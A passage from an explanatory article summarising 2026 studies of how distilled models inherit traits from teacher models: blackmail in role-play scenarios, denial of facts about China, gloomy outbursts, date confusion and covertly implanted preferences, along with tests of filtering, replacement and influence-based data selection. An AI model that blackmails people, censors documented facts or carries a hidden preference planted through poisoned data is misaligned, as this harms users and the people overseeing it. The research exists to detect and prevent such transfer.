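| Misleading prompts | Some prompts, such as trick questions, distort the model's behaviour however well the teacher answers them. |
| Pretraining alone | The trait is already fixed, and no fine-tuning data of this kind would remove it. |

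To tell these apart, they fine-tuned the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the data for Ai2's Olmo 3, keeping the prompts fixed and varying the source of the answers. One set of answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Another was the set Ai2 had used, written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Two more came from Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1.

Date confusion and blackmail persisted with Gemini's answers but not with the ones Ai2 had used, so these traits came largely from the answers. Negative emotion, however, fell when the researchers switched to Olmo's prompts, whichever model had answered them, so it probably came from something specific to Gemini's own fine-tuning prompts.

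Subliminal learning is an unlikely explanation because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash do not share a starting point. The student also differed from the teacher that wrote its training answers, showing less date confusion but more blackmail. The three traits responded differently to the same changes, so a single tendency to "be Gemini" can hardly explain them all.

### Dropping prompts and changing the teacher

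Engels and Nanda then looked for the prompts responsible for each behavior. For date confusion, they picked the 734 prompts for which Gemini's or Olmo's answer mentioned a date. The student showed date confusion when it was trained on Gemini's answers to these prompts and Olmo's answers to the rest, but not when the two sets of answers were swapped. For blackmail, the 540 prompts that had led either model to play a role had the same effect.

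Deleting these prompts while keeping Gemini's other answers had almost no effect on either trait. Gemini's answers to these prompts were enough to cause the trait, and replacing them was enough to prevent it, yet the student still acquired the trait when they were deleted. Engels and Nanda describe this as behaviour leaking in from neighbouring examples to fill the gap.

Deletion may work less well because it leaves the student with no examples of how to treat a date in 2026, so the student has to extrapolate from Gemini's remaining answers. Replacement gives it several hundred examples of another model treating such dates as normal. Cheruvu and colleagues had found the same advantage for replacement with toxic replies. Engels and Nanda caution that replacing an answer changes a model more than removing one does.

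The results for blackmail are less clear than those for dates. Almost every change to the mixture affected the rate of blackmail, including some with no obvious connection to it. Adding Gemini's answers to 89 prompts that one of the models had refused increased the rate, even though these answers made up less than 1% of the data. Role-playing is therefore only one cause of the behaviour. Olmo may also be a poor standard of good conduct here, since it hardly ever identified the opportunity for blackmail.

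The experiments leave two main explanations for date confusion and blackmail. The student may learn an assistant's character from the answers as a whole, much as in the persona account of emergent misalignment, or it may generalise from examples too mild for the filter to catch. Engels and Nanda could not decide between these explanations.

If the student model picks up toxicity from mildly toxic examples that pass the filter, a better filter would, in principle, solve the problem, but it would have to catch a slightly contemptuous tone as well as insults. If the student instead infers a character from thousands of unobjectionable answers, no filter threshold will help, because each answer is acceptable on its own.

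### The same traits in open models

*Open distillation of hereditary traits* (Conmy, 2026) repeated part of this work with models that anyone can download. The teacher and student came from different model families, which largely rules out subliminal learning. The teacher answered 20,000 of Olmo's prompts, and the student trained on the answers with LoRA.

For negative emotion, the teacher was Gemma 3 27B, which tends to write despairing replies when users criticise it, and the student was the base version of Qwen3.5-9B. A language model scored all the training examples for negative emotion from 0 to 10, and Conmy removed the 1,011 that scored 1 or more. The student still averaged 0.68 on the test, higher than a student trained on a Llama model's answers. Some of its outbursts were vivid, including one in which it wrote that it was losing its mind, but most of the scores were 1 or 2, and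 its replies expressed far less distress than its teacher's.

Stricter filtering hardly helped. Conmy combined the judge's verdicts from several passes and removed 1,988 examples, about twice as many as before, but this lowered the average only to 0.63. Nearly all the additional examples were borderline. If mild examples caused the trait, they were either too mild for any pass to detect or harmful only in combination.

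Conmy also tested whether the student was gloomy because it identified as Gemma and imitated descriptions of that model from its pretraining data. He removed every answer that mentioned Google, Gemma or related names. The student stopped identifying itself as Gemma but remained just as gloomy, which is evidence against this explanation.

The other two traits show how much more effective it can be to supply good answers than to delete suspect ones:

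| Trait and student | Before training | Suspect examples deleted | Another model's answers on the relevant prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail, Nemotron 3 Super | 4.7% | 26.2% | 8.7% |
| Denying facts about China, Llama 3.2 3B | about 1% | about 35% | about 5% |

The teacher model in the blackmail experiment was Gemma 4 31B, which blackmailed in nearly every run. The student trained on its unfiltered text blackmailed 25.8% of the time. Deleting the 844 prompts that involved role-playing did not lower this rate, but having Qwen3.5-9B answer those prompts instead removed most of the increase in blackmail.

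In the censorship experiment, the teacher was Qwen3.5-9B, which denied about 44% of the documented facts in questions on subjects such as the Tiananmen massacre. A filter for China-related content flagged only 4 of the 20,000 examples. The student learned to deny such facts from answers on other subjects. Here, Conmy added 660 new prompts about China instead of replacing old ones. With honest answers from Gemma, the denial rate fell to about 5%, and with Qwen's own answers it rose to 48%.

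The subject filter may have been too narrow, however. Conmy mentions later work suggesting that answers about politics in general could be responsible for the censorship result. If so, this is another case where the filter left in examples that resemble the trait without displaying it, as a toxicity filter might remove slurs but leave sneering opinion pieces.

### When the trait did not transfer

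Conmy first tried to transfer Gemma's blackmail behaviour to the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, the same student that had picked up the gloom, but the blackmail rate stayed at 0% to 1%. Llama 3.2 3B reached at most 3%. This is weak evidence that the behaviour did not transfer, because a student can show a trait only if it is able to carry out the behaviour, and nearly half of Llama's responses degenerated into gibberish.

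A larger negative result comes from CTGT, a company that offers models for financial work. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) used DeepSeek V4 Flash to teach financial reasoning to OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. DeepSeek V4 Flash avoids or softens answers on politically sensitive Chinese subjects. They then asked about 76 pairs of political subjects, each matching a Chinese event with a similar one elsewhere, such as the famine of the Great Leap Forward with the Soviet famine in Ukraine. Four language models from different companies scored each answer for censorship from 0 to 100.

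| Model | Chinese subjects | Matched subjects | Average gap between pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (teacher) | 71.2 | 25.8 | 45.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, before training | 15.8 | 15.3 | 0.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, taught by DeepSeek | 14.1 | 15.5 | −1.4 |

The matched subjects are a good control because they distinguish a reluctance to discuss China from a general reluctance to discuss atrocities. On another 76 pairs about economic events, the student again showed no more bias than the original model. CTGT has a commercial interest in the conclusion, since the same article advertises its models and their low cost. But it released the questions, the scoring instructions and the models, so others can check the result.

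This does not contradict Conmy's finding. His student was a small base model that had not been trained in how an assistant should answer political questions, and it learned from answers to many kinds of prompts. GPT-OSS-120B was already trained as an assistant, with its own way of answering, and its new training data covered only finance. Answers about finance may contain little information about how the teacher treats politics, or a model already trained as an assistant may be harder to change. Because the two studies differ in both respects and in the size of the student, comparing them cannot show which difference explains the results.

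For toxicity, the comparison suggests that the risk would be greatest if a developer used a hostile teacher model's answers for a base model's first training as an assistant. None of these studies tested that directly.

### Finding and replacing the responsible documents

If deletion fails because the filter picks the wrong documents, a better way of finding them might work. Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested this in *GhostBusters* (November 26, 2026), using data from an earlier project called Phantom Transfer. The data include answers from a teacher with a hidden preference and corresponding answers from a clean teacher. Researchers using the data know which documents are contaminated and have a harmless substitute for each, which real developers seldom do.

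Rosser and colleagues compared ways of choosing which contaminated documents to replace. One was to have a language model read and judge them. Another was MAGIC, which, like influence functions, estimates how individual training documents affect the finished model. The researchers also developed their own variant, SwapMagic. The results below show how often the student mentioned the subject of its teacher's preference after the researchers replaced 1% of the contaminated documents. These results come from Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), a summary written by a language model, so they deserve some caution.

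| How the researchers chose the documents | Mention rate |
|---|---|
| No replacement | 63% |
| At random | 61% |
| Language-model judge | 54% |
| MAGIC | 37% |
| SwapMagic | 31% |

Replacing 1% of the documents halved the effect when the researchers chose them by their estimated influence on the model. Choosing them by reading reduced the effect much less. The documents that did most to pass on the preference were evidently not the ones that looked most suspicious, and a content filter can only select documents by how they look.

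Replacement generally worked better than deletion here too. Some of that advantage comes simply from adding clean data, since random replacements also helped.

The data's creators may have hidden the preference less well than they intended. Conmy mentions signs that their filters missed indirect associations, such as rain or fish and chips when the teacher favoured Britain. If so, the student would have learned partly from mild examples of the preference, which an ideal reader could have found.

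With SwapMagic, the student still mentioned the subject in 31% of cases. The calculations were slow and required a lot of computing power, and Rosser and colleagues consider the test unrealistically favourable. A developer with a model that has become hostile would have to identify the trait, trace it through a far larger dataset and find another model to write the replacement answers.
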